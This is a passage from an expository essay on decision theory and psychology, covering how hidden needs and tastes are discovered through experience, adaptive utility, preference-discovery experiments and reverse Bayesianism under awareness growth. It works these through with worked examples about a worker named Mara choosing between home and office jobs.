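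A second experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests why so few commuters talk to each other. The researchers asked commuters to imagine either having a conversation with a stranger or trying to have one. The commuters expected trying to be less pleasant, because they thought the other person would not be interested. If everybody reasons this way, everybody stays silent, and the silence looks like evidence that nobody wants to talk.

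Some caution about the size of the benefit is sensible. About 11% of the Londoners told to talk dropped out after hearing their instructions, compared with about 1% of those told to sit alone, so the people who remained may have been more sociable than average. Of those in the talking group who finished, 78% said they had followed the instructions. Schroeder and colleagues kept the other 22% in the analysis, which probably made the benefit look smaller. They also mention a study by Quoidbach and colleagues (2019), in which people reported being less happy among strangers than they had been shortly before. But Quoidbach and colleagues could not tell whether people were talking to the strangers or just sitting near them in a waiting room.

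None of these experiments shows that commuters need to talk to strangers. The participants rated how happy, sad and pleasant their journeys were compared with normal, and a slightly duller journey is not a harm. The Chicago commuters wrongly predicted how pleasant talking would be, which, in the terms used for Mara's choice, is a mistake about a utility. The Londoners predicted this correctly but were wary of starting a conversation because of the chance of being turned away. The same worry could hold back a person who knew that she needed company.

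### Whether repeated experience corrects the forecast

The rats needed very little experience, but people seem to hold on to their expectations about strangers for longer. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies by Gillian Sandstrom and Erica Boothby (2020), some lasting a week, in which people consistently underestimated how much they would like strangers and enjoy talking to them, and how well they would manage the conversations.

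In *Talking to Strangers* (2022), Sandstrom, Boothby and Gus Cooney later tested whether practice would help. Their participants played a week-long scavenger hunt in which they repeatedly had to find strangers and start conversations. Compared with a control group, they became less worried about rejection and more confident that they could hold a conversation. Their predictions became more accurate over the week, and the benefits lasted at least a week after the game ended.

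This is good evidence that enough experience can correct people's forecasts, but weaker evidence that it changes what they want. Someone who stops expecting rejection may talk to strangers more often while caring about conversation no more than before. The game also gave people a reason to start talking, which the commuters lacked. People who avoid conversations because they expect them to go badly will not get the experience that would correct that expectation.

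Living through a long period of isolation may not be enough to correct people's beliefs about it either. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Does dispositional preference for solitude predict better psychological outcomes*, found that people overestimate how well someone else's liking for solitude predicts how that person will fare. They found no sign that these beliefs had become more accurate two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest that people who seek solitude may miss out on support because others assume they are fine. If Mara were known for liking peace and quiet, her friends might have made the same assumption.

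### Needs as motives and as requirements

Kennon Sheldon has pointed out that psychologists use "need" in two ways. In one tradition, a need is a motive, which is closer to a want. It is a tendency to seek a certain kind of experience, and it is stronger in some people than in others. In the other tradition, a need is a requirement, something everybody must have to do well. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory belongs to this second tradition and lists three requirements: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection with other people). Mara's need for company is a requirement in this sense.

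In Sheldon's two-process account, a person who lacks a required experience feels the lack and looks for a way to make it up, and getting the experience then rewards whatever she did to get it. Either process can happen without the other. She may do something that doesn't supply what she lacks, or she may have a satisfying experience she wasn't looking for.

In *A Two-Process View of Facebook Use and Relatedness Need-Satisfaction* (2011), Sheldon, Neetu Abad and Christian Hinsch tested this account by studying Facebook use. They measured connection and disconnection separately, and found that people who used the site more reported more of both. These findings fit together if feeling disconnected leads people to use Facebook and using it makes them feel connected. In a further study, participants gave up Facebook for 48 hours, and their sense of connection fell. Those who came to feel more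 disconnected during that time used the site more afterwards than the others did, but changes in connection did not predict later use.

This fits the idea that people who lack something come to seek it. However, the researchers could take Facebook away, but they did not decide who would feel disconnected, so some other difference between people could explain both the feeling and the later use. The participants also already used Facebook and knew what it offered, like rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. The study therefore doesn't show what people do about a lack they have not noticed, or one they have never had the means to relieve.

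### Evidence of a new final aim

A thirsty rat that learns to press a lever for sugar solution may only want to relieve its thirst. Researchers can test this by removing the thirst and seeing whether the rat still seeks the solution. The pill that restored Mara's sleep would test her in much the same way, by removing the original reason for her new goal.

Rigoli describes an experiment of this kind by John Parkinson and colleagues. They repeatedly showed rats a visual signal before giving them sugar solution. They then paired the solution with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that it was no longer worth having. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the signal. The rats kept pressing it, though they should have stopped if they had valued the signal merely as a step towards the sugar. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become valuable to them in its own right.

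This is stronger evidence of a changed aim than anything in the experiments on thirst or conversation, but experience had made the signal a new end for the rats even though they did not need it. The same could happen to a person, so coming to value company for its own sake would not show that she had needed it all along. To show that, we would have to know how she fared without it.

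## Learning a fixed utility function, or letting the function change

Thirsty rats often had to taste a drink while thirsty before they would work for it. A theorist can say either that the rat discovered a fixed taste for the drink or that its utility function changed. Likewise, an office job may always have suited Mara better than she believed, or it may have come to suit her. Economists have built formal models of both possibilities, and the models differ on how a need can stay hidden and what the agent has to learn before her behaviour improves.

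### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

In 1955 Herbert Simon remarked that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Twenty years later, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed this idea into a theory they called adaptive utility, in which an agent can be uncertain about her own utility function as well as about the world. She gives a probability to each utility function she might have and chooses the act with the highest average utility across them, weighted by those probabilities. Afterwards she compares how much she enjoyed the result with how much she had expected to, and revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence.

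Suppose Mara works at home and knows that this is worth 5 to her in each period. She has seen an office job advertised, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it would be worth 10 a period to her and a 0.7 chance that it would be worth only 2. The job's expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 a period, so she prefers to stay at home.

Now suppose the firm lets her visit for a day. She thinks the day would go better than expected with probability 0.8 if the job suits her, and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. If it does go well, Bayes's rule gives

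P(job suits her, given a good day) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46.

The job is now worth about 5.7 to her on average, and she takes it. After a disappointing day, the probability would have fallen to 0.125 and the average to 3. So her preference between the two jobs can reverse even though her underlying tastes stay the same.

A single experience can be hard to interpret. Cyert and DeGroot point out that how much someone will enjoy a steak dinner at a particular restaurant is closely tied to how well the restaurant cooks steak. If Mara's day at the office went badly, she might dislike offices, or she might just have met a manager who didn't suit her.

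Mara also has to put all the utility functions she might have on a common scale before averaging them. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so doubling every number in it leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But if she doubled the numbers in just one of the functions, it would count for twice as much in her average. Houlding (2008) writes in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that theorists had paid little attention to adaptive utility since Cyert and DeGroot introduced it, and had not examined its foundations. Houlding constructs a common scale and argues that an agent who accepts the traditional axioms of preference should maximise her expected adaptive utility.

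### When trying something is worth the cost

Most employers don't offer trial days. Suppose Mara can find out what the office job is worth to her only by doing it for a whole period, and she can go back to working at home afterwards. If she has only one period left to work, the information is useless and she should stay at home, since 5 is more than 4.4.

If she has two periods left, her choice also depends on how much she cares about the second. Economists represent this with a discount factor, β, the value she now places on one unit of utility in the next period. If she stays at home for both periods, she gets 5 + 5β. If she tries the office first, she expects 4.4 in the first period. In the second, she will keep the office job if it turned out to be worth 10 and go home if it didn't. That gives her 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 on average, so her expected total is 4.4 + 6.5β.

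Trying the office is better if 4.4 + 6.5β is more than 5 + 5β, which means β must be greater than 0.4. Mara may therefore take a job she expects to enjoy less and will probably leave. She gives up 0.6 now for a 30% chance of gaining 5 later. If she has many periods ahead of her, she can be less patient and still find it worthwhile. With infinitely many periods, the threshold for β falls to about 0.29.

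An observer could easily mistake experimentation for a change in taste. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke 2017) describes Alice, who knows how much she likes buses but has never used Uber. She starts a new job tomorrow and will walk to it, so she takes the bus to work today. During the day she learns that she will be staying in her old job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. Her tastes and her beliefs about Uber may have been the same all day, but by the evening she had more commutes ahead of her, so it was useful to find out whether she liked it. Someone who inferred her preferences directly from her choices would instead conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening.

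To separate these motives, Cooke considers choices between pairs, each made up of something to consume today and a menu to choose from tomorrow. If Alice takes the bus today, she learns nothing and would happily commit to the bus tomorrow, perhaps by buying a monthly pass. If she takes an Uber today, she would rather keep both options open in case she loves it. Because her wish for flexibility tomorrow depends on what she does today, an observer can infer that she is unsure of her tastes.

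In a slightly simplified form, Cooke's formula for the value of consuming c today and choosing from menu A tomorrow is

W(c, A) = Σ μ(u) × [u(c) + β × V(A, given u(c))], summed over every utility function u she might have.

Here μ(u) is the probability she gives to u being her utility function, and u(c) is what today's consumption, c, is worth to her under u. V is the expected worth of the best option on tomorrow's menu, once she has learned what c is worth. For Mara, trying the office and then choosing freely is worth 0.3 × (10 + 10β) + 0.7 × (2 + 5β), which is the 4.4 + 6.5β calculated above. If she tried the office but had to go home afterwards, she would get 4.4 + 5β. Being able to stay at the office is therefore worth 1.5β to her if she tries it first, and nothing if she spends the first period at home.

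Cooke's axioms state the conditions an agent's choices must meet for a formula of this kind to represent them. For each thing she might consume today, her ranking of tomorrow's menus must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy a version of the independence condition. She must never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. A technical condition keeps the number of possible utility functions finite, and further axioms ensure that she updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule. Cooke deals with the problem of scale by assuming that one option is best and another worst whatever her tastes turn out to be, and setting their utilities at 1 and 0.

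One reason to use menus to measure an agent's uncertainty about her own tastes is that bets on those tastes are difficult to settle. Decision theorists usually measure an agent's beliefs by the bets she will accept. But if an insurer promised to pay Mara whenever she turned out to dislike the office, only Mara could know whether she disliked it, and the payment would give her a reason to say she did.

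A person's wish for flexibility does not always reveal which tastes she thinks she might have. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, give an example with three options, a, b and c. Someone prefers a menu of all three to any menu of two, and any menu of two to a single option. She might think her true ranking, from best to worst, is abc, bca or cab, or she might think it is acb, bac or cba. Either set of rankings would explain her choices among menus. Piermont and colleagues show that an observer can distinguish the two sets by offering menus of consumption sequences, while Cooke does so with lotteries.

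The two models also differ on how much an agent learns from a single experience. Cooke's agent learns exactly how much utility an option gives her the first time she tries it. In the model of Piermont and colleagues, she learns only how the options she has tried compare, so she has to try at least two. In both models, she can learn about an option she hasn't tried from one she has, if she thinks her tastes for the two are related. For example, Alice might learn about Uber by using its competitor Lyft. Similarly, Mara's weekly meeting could have taught her something about office work.

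### Why some tastes are never learned

Suppose Mara is less optimistic and thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the office job would be worth 10 to her. Its average worth is then 2.8, so she expects to lose 2.2 by trying it and to gain 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in every later period. If her discount factor is 0.8, those gains are worth only 2 to her now, even if she works for ever, so she should never try the office. If the job would in fact have been worth 10, she loses 5 in every period of her working life, even though her calculations were correct.

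Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) develop this argument in general form in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*. They show that if people have to learn their tastes by experience, they will learn some and never learn others, because trying something new means giving up something else. People are less likely to learn a taste if they are impatient, risk averse, poor or short-lived. The same is true if the thing is rare, expensive, available only in large quantities, or initially less attractive than the alternatives.

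An option is less worth trying if it will rarely be available again. In Mara's two-period problem, with the chance of success back at 0.3, suppose the office job will be available in the second period only with probability q. The benefit of trying it falls from 1.5β to 1.5qβ, while the loss from trying it stays at 0.6. If q is below 0.4, even someone who cares about the future as much as the present should not try it.

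Quantity matters for a similar reason. Suppose Mara has three periods left and doesn't discount the future. If she can leave the office after one period, trying it is worth 4.4 + 6.5 + 6.5 = 17.4, compared with 15 for staying at home. If the contract ties her to it for two periods, trying it is worth only 4.4 + 4.4 + 6.5 = 15.3. A longer contract or slightly less patience could keep her at home.

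One of the three economists behind this theory avoided celeriac for years because she expected to dislike it, then tried some and liked it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) tell this story in *Preference Discovery* before describing an online experiment in which 646 people played a shopping game for money.

In each round, a participant had three or six coins to spend. Bread was always available and was worth 65 points a unit. Ten imaginary fruits each appeared in a quarter or a half of the rounds. Every fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a guess, which could be off by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Once they bought one unit of a fruit, the software showed them its true value. Half the conditions lasted 10 rounds and half lasted 20.

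| At the end of the game | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every fruit worth more than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum possible | 90.7% | 95.4% |

Participants in the longer game had seen 98.5% of the goods on average by the end, so they had ample opportunity to try everything. But 75% of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but missed at least one that really was better. Participants with higher incomes were more likely to try everything: 36% of those with six coins a round did so, compared with 27% of those with three.

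The participants also became too pessimistic. Their guesses were right on average at the start, but by round 20 they were underestimating the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points. Someone who overestimates a fruit will probably buy it and discover the mistake, but an underestimate goes uncorrected because the person leaves the fruit alone. The same asymmetry might help explain why commuters who had never spoken to a stranger on a train expected it to be unpleasant.

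People also lost earnings when they knew their tastes. In 21% of choices, they bought a good whose value they knew when they could have had another that they knew was worth more. They also explored less strategically than Cooke's Alice. People with 20 rounds to play had more to gain from early exploration than people with 10, but they did not try more goods in the first round.

A more basic limitation is that the experimenters gave each participant a fixed set of values and paid them according to those values. The game shows how people explore when their tastes are hidden and stable, but it can't show that people's real tastes are hidden and stable. Its most useful lesson is that stable behaviour doesn't prove that people know what they like. If Mara works at home for ten years and never considers leaving, an economist might conclude that she knows her tastes, but she may only have stopped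 exploring.

### Explaining changes of taste as changes in knowledge or skill

People often come to enjoy an activity more as they do it. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists can explain such cases better by assuming that tastes stay fixed than by assuming that they change. In their theory, people use purchases, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as music appreciation, and their taste for it never changes.

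Suppose a listener's appreciation equals his hours of listening multiplied by his skill. If an hour of his time is worth £15 and his skill is 1, each unit of appreciation costs him £15. After years of listening, his skill has risen to 3, so each unit costs £5. He now consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper, and may spend more time on music. His early listening was partly an investment, since it increased the appreciation he gets from each later hour.

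Heroin works in the opposite direction, because past use reduces how much euphoria each dose provides. Suppose ten doses used to provide ten units of euphoria, and each dose now provides half as much. If the user cuts back only to eight units, she needs 16 doses. She takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though her taste for euphoria is the same. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin addiction results from a demand that responds little to price, whereas the usual view is that addiction causes this lack of response.

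They treat advertising as a source of knowledge, true or false, about what a product provides. They explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which people can satisfy only with new things because everybody else soon copies the old ones.

This theory could explain Mara's story in two ways. She may have learned that company produces something she always wanted, such as good sleep. Or she may have become better at getting on with colleagues, so that an hour with them gave her more than it used to. The second explanation differs from discovering a hidden taste, because the office might really have been worth only 2 to her at first and 10 after some practice. If she was discovering a taste, we might expect most of the change to come with her first real experience of the job. A skill would usually build up more slowly, and might fade after a long spell at home.

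Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove their thesis directly and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. The thesis does make predictions, for instance that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce its use only slightly. But a theorist can protect the assumption of fixed tastes almost indefinitely by adding to the list of things people have always wanted. If Mara still wanted colleagues once she was sleeping well, the theorist could say she had always wanted fellowship as well as sleep. Unless adding fellowship helps to predict something else, such as how large a pay cut she would accept, it only redescribes the change it was supposed to explain.

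In Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising, a product provides more of what a consumer wants if she believes it does, whether or not she is right. This is reasonable for predicting what people will buy, but a model that measures benefits by belief cannot represent needs that people don't believe they have.

Theorists can hold some of an agent's attitudes fixed and let others change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models. The first explains every change of preference by new information, and the second also lets the agent's prior beliefs change. Both hold her fundamental desires fixed. The third, more general model lets those desires change too.

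### A change of utility that makes up for ignorance

In 1984 Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod showed that an agent whose utility function changes can do better than one whose function stays fixed, if both have the same mistaken picture of the world. Their example is a factory manager who divides a fixed amount of labour between production and maintenance. Let x be the amount she gives to production. With small numbers chosen for illustration, the factory's true output is

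y = −x² + 10x − 8.

The loss of 8 comes from theft, which the manager doesn't know about. She believes output is −x² + bx, and she has to estimate b from experience. After each period she sets her estimate to y/x + x, the value of b that would explain the output y she has just seen. She then sets x to half that estimate, which would maximise output if the estimate were right.

Suppose she begins at x = 5. Output is 17, so she estimates b at 17/5 + 5 = 8.4 and moves to x = 4.2. Output there is 16.36, so her estimate falls to about 8.1 and she moves to about 4.05. She eventually settles at x = 4, where output is 16 and her estimate of b is 8. In effect, she has blamed her production workers for the loss caused by theft and given them less to do. Her theory predicts an output of −16 + 32 = 16, which matches what she gets, so she has no reason to suspect anything, even though she would have produced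 17 by staying at x = 5.

Suppose that she also values production work for its own sake, at w per unit, so that her utility is y + wx. She will then choose x = (b + w)/2, using her estimate of b. At x = 5 that estimate is 8.4, so w = 1.6 would keep her there, since (8.4 + 1.6)/2 = 5. She believes that staying there gives up some output, because she estimates that x = 4.2 would produce 17.64 instead of 17. In fact, moving to 4.2 would reduce output to 16.36, so her fondness for production work offsets an error in her estimate that she doesn't know about.

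Cohen and Axelrod let surprise determine how w changes. Surprise, D, is the utility she gets minus the utility she expected, and the rule for positive x is

new w = old w + [(x − previous x)/x] × (D/x).

If she has increased production work and things go better than expected, she comes to value it more. She also values it more if she has reduced it and is disappointed. In this factory, one of these always happens when she changes x. Her last estimate of b was 10 − 8/(previous x), and subtracting the output this predicts from the true output gives

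D = 8 × (x − previous x)/(previous x).

So she is pleasantly surprised when she has raised x and unpleasantly surprised when she has lowered it. The rule therefore changes w by 8 × (x − previous x)² / (previous x × x²), which is never negative. Her attachment to production work grows whenever she changes x and stops growing once she keeps x the same.

How close this brings her to the best output depends on where she begins. The table shows where the process ends if w starts at zero. If w instead stayed fixed at zero, a manager starting from any of these points would end at x = 4 with an output of 16.

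| Starting x | Final w | Final x | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.39 | 16.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 4.04 | 16.08 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 4.39 | 16.63 |

If the manager starts at 2 or 8, she recovers a little over 60% of the missing unit of output. If she starts at 4, she is never surprised, so her utility never changes. If she starts at the best point, she drifts almost all the way down to 4, because her moves are too small to produce much surprise. If she starts at 1.2, she ends up slightly past the best point, at about 5.06. The rule has no mechanism for steering w to 1.6 or bringing it back down if it goes too high.

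Cohen and Axelrod compare the managers' output, which is fair in one important respect. Comparing their utilities would have favoured the manager who enjoyed production work simply because of that enjoyment. But a defender of fixed utility could object that the manager should have improved her theory instead of changing her utility. Outputs of 16 at x = 4 and 17 at x = 5 are enough to work out both b and the loss, if her theory allows for a loss. Changing her utility helps because her theory omits the fixed loss, and she can't discover it by updating within that theory.

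The factory needs x = 5 to reach its highest output, so the manager has a relative need that she doesn't recognise. When her values shift, she comes closer to meeting it without learning that it exists. Similarly, if Mara grew fond of her walks to the post office, she could come closer to meeting her need for company without learning that she has it.

An aim acquired this way can become a handicap if the agent later learns the truth. Suppose the manager has reached w = 1.6 and x = 5, and then discovers the theft. She now knows that b is 10, but if she still values production work at 1.6 a unit, she will choose x = (10 + 1.6)/2 = 5.8. Output falls from 17 to 16.36, and to restore it she would have to stop valuing production work for its own sake.

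## Discovering an outcome one had never considered

Mara may not have considered isolation at all when she chose to work at home, just as the factory manager had not considered theft. Theorists use the term "awareness growth" for cases where an agent comes to consider an act or outcome she had not considered before. They disagree about how her beliefs should then change.

### Why Bayes's rule cannot add a possibility

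Under Bayes's rule, an agent starts with a list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 1. When she learns something, she removes the possibilities it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1 again, so her list can get shorter but never longer. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) presents a theory of how the list grows.

Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, explains why the usual rule fails here. The old possibilities already have all the probability between them, so the agent has none left for a new one and must give it 0. It then stays at 0 whatever evidence E she receives, because

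P(new, given E) = P(new and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

Under this rule, a physicist hearing of general relativity for the first time would have to give it no chance of being true, and no observation could ever change her mind.

Never having thought of something also differs from thinking it impossible. If Mara had been certain that she would not be isolated, she should have been willing to bet all her savings on it. Schipper (*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, 2025) notes that someone who is unaware of an event acts as if both the event and its opposite were impossible. Mara had never considered isolation, so a bet that she would avoid it would have attracted her no more than a bet that she would suffer it.

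Mara could perhaps have reserved some probability for "something else". But Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that an agent can make much sense of a possibility she can't specify. Mara would also have trouble deciding what such a possibility was worth, although Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their own theory to people who expect to discover something they can't yet describe.

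### Building the list of possibilities

In Savage's theory, the agent starts with a complete list of states, which are the ways the world might be. Karni and Vierø instead build the list from the acts and consequences she knows about. They define a state as a function that assigns one consequence to each act, so if she knew which state was true, she would know what every act would lead to.

Suppose Mara cares only about whether a job leaves her rested (x) or worn out (y). She is choosing between a home job and an office job, so there are four states: xx, xy, yx and yy. The first letter gives the result of the home job and the second that of the office job. In xy, for example, the home job would leave her rested and the office job would leave her worn out. In general, m acts and n consequences give nᵐ states.

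If Mara now thinks of a third consequence, isolation (z), the number of states rises from 2² = 4 to 3² = 9. If she instead discovers a third act, such as renting a desk in a shared office, the number rises to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two according to whether the shared office would leave her rested or worn out.

An agent who already knows of an act and a consequence can also discover that the act may lead to the consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but did not realise that the bowls could contribute to it by giving the mosquitoes that carried it a place to breed. Similarly, Mara might have known that people can become isolated but thought it impossible for anyone with a weekly meeting. Her list would then have included states with isolation all along, but she would have given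 them all a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø call the full list the conceivable state space, and the states with positive probability the feasible state space.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Their rule for revising beliefs is that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is her probability after it, then

P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t), for any two old states s and t with positive probability.

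The agent makes room for the new states by reducing the probability of each old state by the same proportion. This is "reverse" Bayesianism because, if she later learned that the new states were impossible, Bayes's rule would return her to her original beliefs.

Suppose Mara gives the four old states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. She then thinks of isolation and decides there is a 0.2 chance of it in the home job and none in the office job. She reduces the total probability of the old states to 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 equally between the two new states she considers possible.

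| State | Home job | Office job | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | rested | rested | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| xy | rested | worn out | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| yx | worn out | rested | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| yy | worn out | worn out | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| zx | isolated | rested | not considered | 0.1 |
| zy | isolated | worn out | not considered | 0.1 |
| xz, yz, zz | any | isolated | not considered | 0 |

Let being rested be worth 1 to her, being worn out 0, and being isolated −2. Before the discovery, the home job scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the office job scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. After it,

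EU(home) = 0.32 + 0.24 − (2 × 0.2) = 0.16

EU(office) = 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.58

Mara now prefers the office, even though the values of rest and exhaustion have not changed and xx is still four times as likely as yy.

Discovering the shared office could not have had this effect. When an agent discovers a new act, the states that replace each old state have the same total probability as the old state had. The home and office jobs would therefore have kept their scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and Mara would have changed her plans only if the shared office was better than both.

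### The axioms behind the rule

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery. They add axioms that connect her old preferences to her new ones.

One of these, awareness consistency, concerns bets that differ only on the old states. Suppose Mara can bet on which state is true, and will be rested if she wins and worn out if she loses. At first she prefers betting on xy to betting on yx, because xy has a probability of 0.3 and yx has 0.2. Awareness consistency requires her to keep this preference after she thinks of isolation, as long as the two bets give the same result as each other in every new state. Applied to all such bets, the axiom keeps the ratios between the old states' probabilities fixed.

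The other, invariant risk preferences, concerns lotteries over the old consequences. If Mara preferred a sure but mediocre result to a gamble between two old outcomes, she must still prefer it after the discovery. Her new utility function therefore matches the old one on everything she had already considered, apart from arbitrary changes of scale, and also assigns a value to isolation.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that the second axiom follows from the first, given expected utility. Suppose one bet gives lottery p in every old state, another gives lottery q, and both have identical results in the new states. By awareness consistency, Mara must rank these bets after the discovery as she ranked p and q before it. But the bets differ only in offering p or q, so she will rank them as she now ranks p and q. Her ranking of p and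 q therefore stays the same. Anyone who thinks that discovering isolation could also change how much Mara cares about rest must reject awareness consistency as well.

Schipper mentions that he and Ma tested invariant risk preferences in 2017 and could not reject the axiom. However, their participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries, a much smaller discovery than Mara's.

In a March 2012 draft, Karni and Vierø (2012) gave a different motivation for their axiom linking old and new preferences, based on the idea that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs do not change. On this view, Mara always cared about having her basic needs met, and she has discovered another way in which they could go unmet. This resembles Stigler and Becker's view that people have fixed tastes for the things they ultimately want. The axiom in the later version requires less, since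 it fixes only how an agent ranks outcomes she has already considered. It would hold even if Mara's dislike of isolation had nothing to do with any need.

### The missing numbers

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get. Suppose Mara gives them a total of w, still divided equally. The home job then scores 0.7 − 2.7w and the office job scores 0.6 − 0.1w. She should move to the office if w is more than about 0.04, so she should stay at home if she puts the chance of isolation at 3% but move if she puts it at 5%.

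Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, because it doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with. The comparison is fair, but an ordinary Bayesian chooses her starting probabilities only once. An agent whose awareness grows must make a new judgement after every discovery, and an observer who knew all her earlier beliefs could not predict that judgement.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill part of the gap by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. (The March 2012 draft also has an axiom called act independence, but it is a different assumption.) Mara still has to find out that the home job carries a 0.2 chance of isolation. If this chance doesn't depend on how the office job would turn out, she can work out how to divide the 0.2. The probability of zx must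 be 0.2 times the total probability that the office would leave her rested:

P⁺(zx) = 0.2 × (0.32 + 0.16 + P⁺(zx))

This gives 0.12 for zx and leaves 0.08 for zy. The office job then scores 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.6, as it did before. This seems sensible, since Mara has discovered something about working at home and nothing about offices. When she divided the 0.2 equally, she implicitly assumed that a person who would be isolated at home is also more likely to be worn out at the office.

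That assumption might be right, but Chakravarty and colleagues point out that the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex are related, because both depend on how common the virus is. If Mara knew how strongly isolation at home was correlated with exhaustion at the office, she could still work out the division. Their assumption also requires the old outcomes to be independent of each other, which Mara's original figures don't quite satisfy, since 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42, not 0.4. The calculation above requires only the new outcome to be independent.

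The rule also doesn't determine the value of isolation, which matters as much as its probability. With the original weights, the home job scores 0.56 plus 0.2 times the value of isolation, and the office job scores 0.58, so Mara should switch if isolation is worth less than 0.1. Isolation doesn't have to be worse than exhaustion for this to happen, because the new states also reduce her chance of being rested at home.

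An observer who sees only which job Mara picks therefore can't tell whether she has followed the rule. Chakravarty and colleagues report a similar criticism by Chambers and Hayashi (2018), who showed that discovering a new consequence leads to no definite prediction about choices among the acts actually available. Schipper thinks the criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself.

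Karni and Vierø assume that the agent has a complete ranking after the discovery, so Mara must know what isolation is worth to her as soon as she thinks of it. The experiments on thirst make this doubtful, since rats that knew a drink existed often had to taste it while thirsty before they valued it. We can allow for this by adding the uncertainty about tastes that Cyert and DeGroot described. If Mara thinks that isolation might be worth either −2 or 0.8, she should switch only if she thinks the probability of −2 is above 0.25. She may therefore recognise a need for company only after discovering that isolation could happen and then, separately, that it would harm her.

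### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. An affair now seems less likely to him, relative to friendship, than it did before, and this change does not seem irrational.

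The ratio changes because the new possibility would also explain what he saw, and it fits friendship better than an affair. Steele and Stefánsson argue more generally that the ratio between two old propositions should change if the new possibility is evidence for one over the other.

They apply the rule more widely than Karni and Vierø do. In Karni and Vierø's model, each new state is incompatible with every old one, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible there. Mara's example shows the difference. The ratios between her old states stayed the same, but the ratio of "the office would leave me rested" to "the office would leave me worn out" fell from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. This could happen because both propositions are true in some of the new states as well as some of the old.

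A natural repair is to require only that her old beliefs stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. Mara satisfies this condition, because 0.48/0.8 is still 0.6. But Steele and Stefánsson think the condition fails when a discovery divides old possibilities without adding separate ones. Suppose someone wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. She knows that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. The old possibilities all remain, but their relative probabilities have changed.

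Similarly, once Mara thinks about isolation, she might remember that in earlier jobs she slept best after busy days with colleagues. She would then have reason to raise the probability of xx relative to xy, although neither state involves isolation.

A defender of the rule could say that Mara first became aware of isolation, which left the old ratios unchanged, and then remembered some evidence, which changed them in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this division into two steps artificial, because the second step would be a spontaneous change of belief that is hard to justify. Their objection is stronger for the film than for Mara, whose memory is separate evidence and might come to her days later. Romanovskiy also rejects the rule as a universal norm, but thinks it can still be part of a wider procedure for revising beliefs.

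Whether people learn new facts together or one at a time can affect what they do. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He thinks it gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that without it he will have to wait until next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it might end his career, and the need for rehabilitation rules out competing next month. He should refuse the drug if he learns both facts at once, but if he first learns only that it might end his career, he may still take it for the chance of an early return.

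Karni and colleagues allow a discovery to eliminate old states in this way and require probability ratios to stay constant only among the states that survive. They suggest testing whether people revise their beliefs in one step or two by asking them for their odds right after a discovery and again later.

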